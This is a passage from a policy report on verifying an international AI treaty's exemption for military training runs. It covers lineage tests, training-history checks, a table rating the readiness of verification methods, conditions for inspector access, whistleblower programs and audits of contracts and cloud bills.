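*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses another trace, the higher probability that a model assigns to examples it was fine-tuned on. If the ministry gave inspectors harmless samples of the exempt model's writing, they could check for the same effect in a civilian model.

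A match would justify an inspection more easily than a penalty. Suppose a test catches 90% of real descendants and wrongly flags 5% of other models, and that 2% of civilian models descend from an exempt one. Inspectors would flag about seven of every 100 civilian models, and about five of those would not be descendants.

Examining the civilian model's training history may be easier. The developer would show that the model began with random parameters, and inspectors would re-run selected parts of the training to confirm the record, without examining the exempt model. This would expose a civilian model copied or adapted from the exempt one, but a developer might still train the civilian model on the exempt model's outputs and describe them as text bought elsewhere.

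### Which methods are ready

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate assumes that armed forces use AI for secret work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, based on chips, external devices and people. They consider whistleblower programs close to ready, but expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced substantially.

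| Method | State of development | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Usable now | Access to the buildings |
| Whistleblower programs | Close to ready | Legal protection and safe channels |
| Satellite images | In use | Better detection of small or disguised sites |
| Sealed declarations | Prototype for warheads | A standard format and agreed hash functions |
| Power measurements | Experiments on single chips | Tests on whole clusters and against adaptive cheats |
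| Tests of descent | Experiments on small or public models | Reliable error rates for frontier models |
| Data fingerprints at the site boundary | Design | A working device |
| Neutral data center for secret comparisons | Proposal | Construction, and both sides' trust |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that meters inside chips and cryptographic proofs of training are not yet good enough for governance. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend on in-person inspections of data centers. Scher and Thiergart regard physical access as a substitute for much of the missing technology, but governments are least willing to grant it at military sites.

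The government could make access easier by putting exempt chips in a building with no other military work, so that an inspector counting the chips would see little else. Harack and colleagues list keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites as a best practice. American plans to put commercial data centers on military bases would make such inspections harder.

### When inspectors cannot get in

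*Verification methods for international AI agreements* separates the methods that need the inspected state's approval from those that need little or none. Without approval, other states can still use satellites and spies. They would probably find the example run's site and could estimate its power, but they could not count its chips or test its model. The treaty can make that refusal costly:

> A run keeps its exemption only while inspectors can count the chips at its site and read the power meter.

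If the state shut out the inspectors on 20 March, the example run would become civilian and would have to stop on 29 March. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can already treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation. The state could keep the inspectors out and continue the run, but it would then be in open breach of the treaty.

The clause doesn't help with a site that nobody has found, or with commercial plans that the developer has hidden. People who worked on the project could reveal both. Suppose 200 employees know that the developer plans to sell the example model, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 87%, compared with 18% if only 20 employees know. Real chances are not independent, because colleagues influence one another, and the threat of prison for revealing secrets could lower them all. A treaty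 could protect reports limited to a run's dates, size and customers, which an employee can describe without discussing military tasks.

Contract auditors could check some of the same facts. An auditor from a neutral country could read the files under an oath of secrecy and answer only yes-or-no questions from inspectors, such as whether the ministry paid most of the cost, whether the contract existed before training began, and whether the developer has reserved chips for a public launch.

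The audits in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would compare cloud companies' bills with their records of which customer used which chips. The companies would also share information, because a customer could split its work among several of them. They would report twice a year, so the example run could begin and end between two reports. A developer that owns its chips would have no cloud bill. Auditors would have to use electricity bills and chip purchases, which could help them estimate the size of a run but would give them little information about its purpose.
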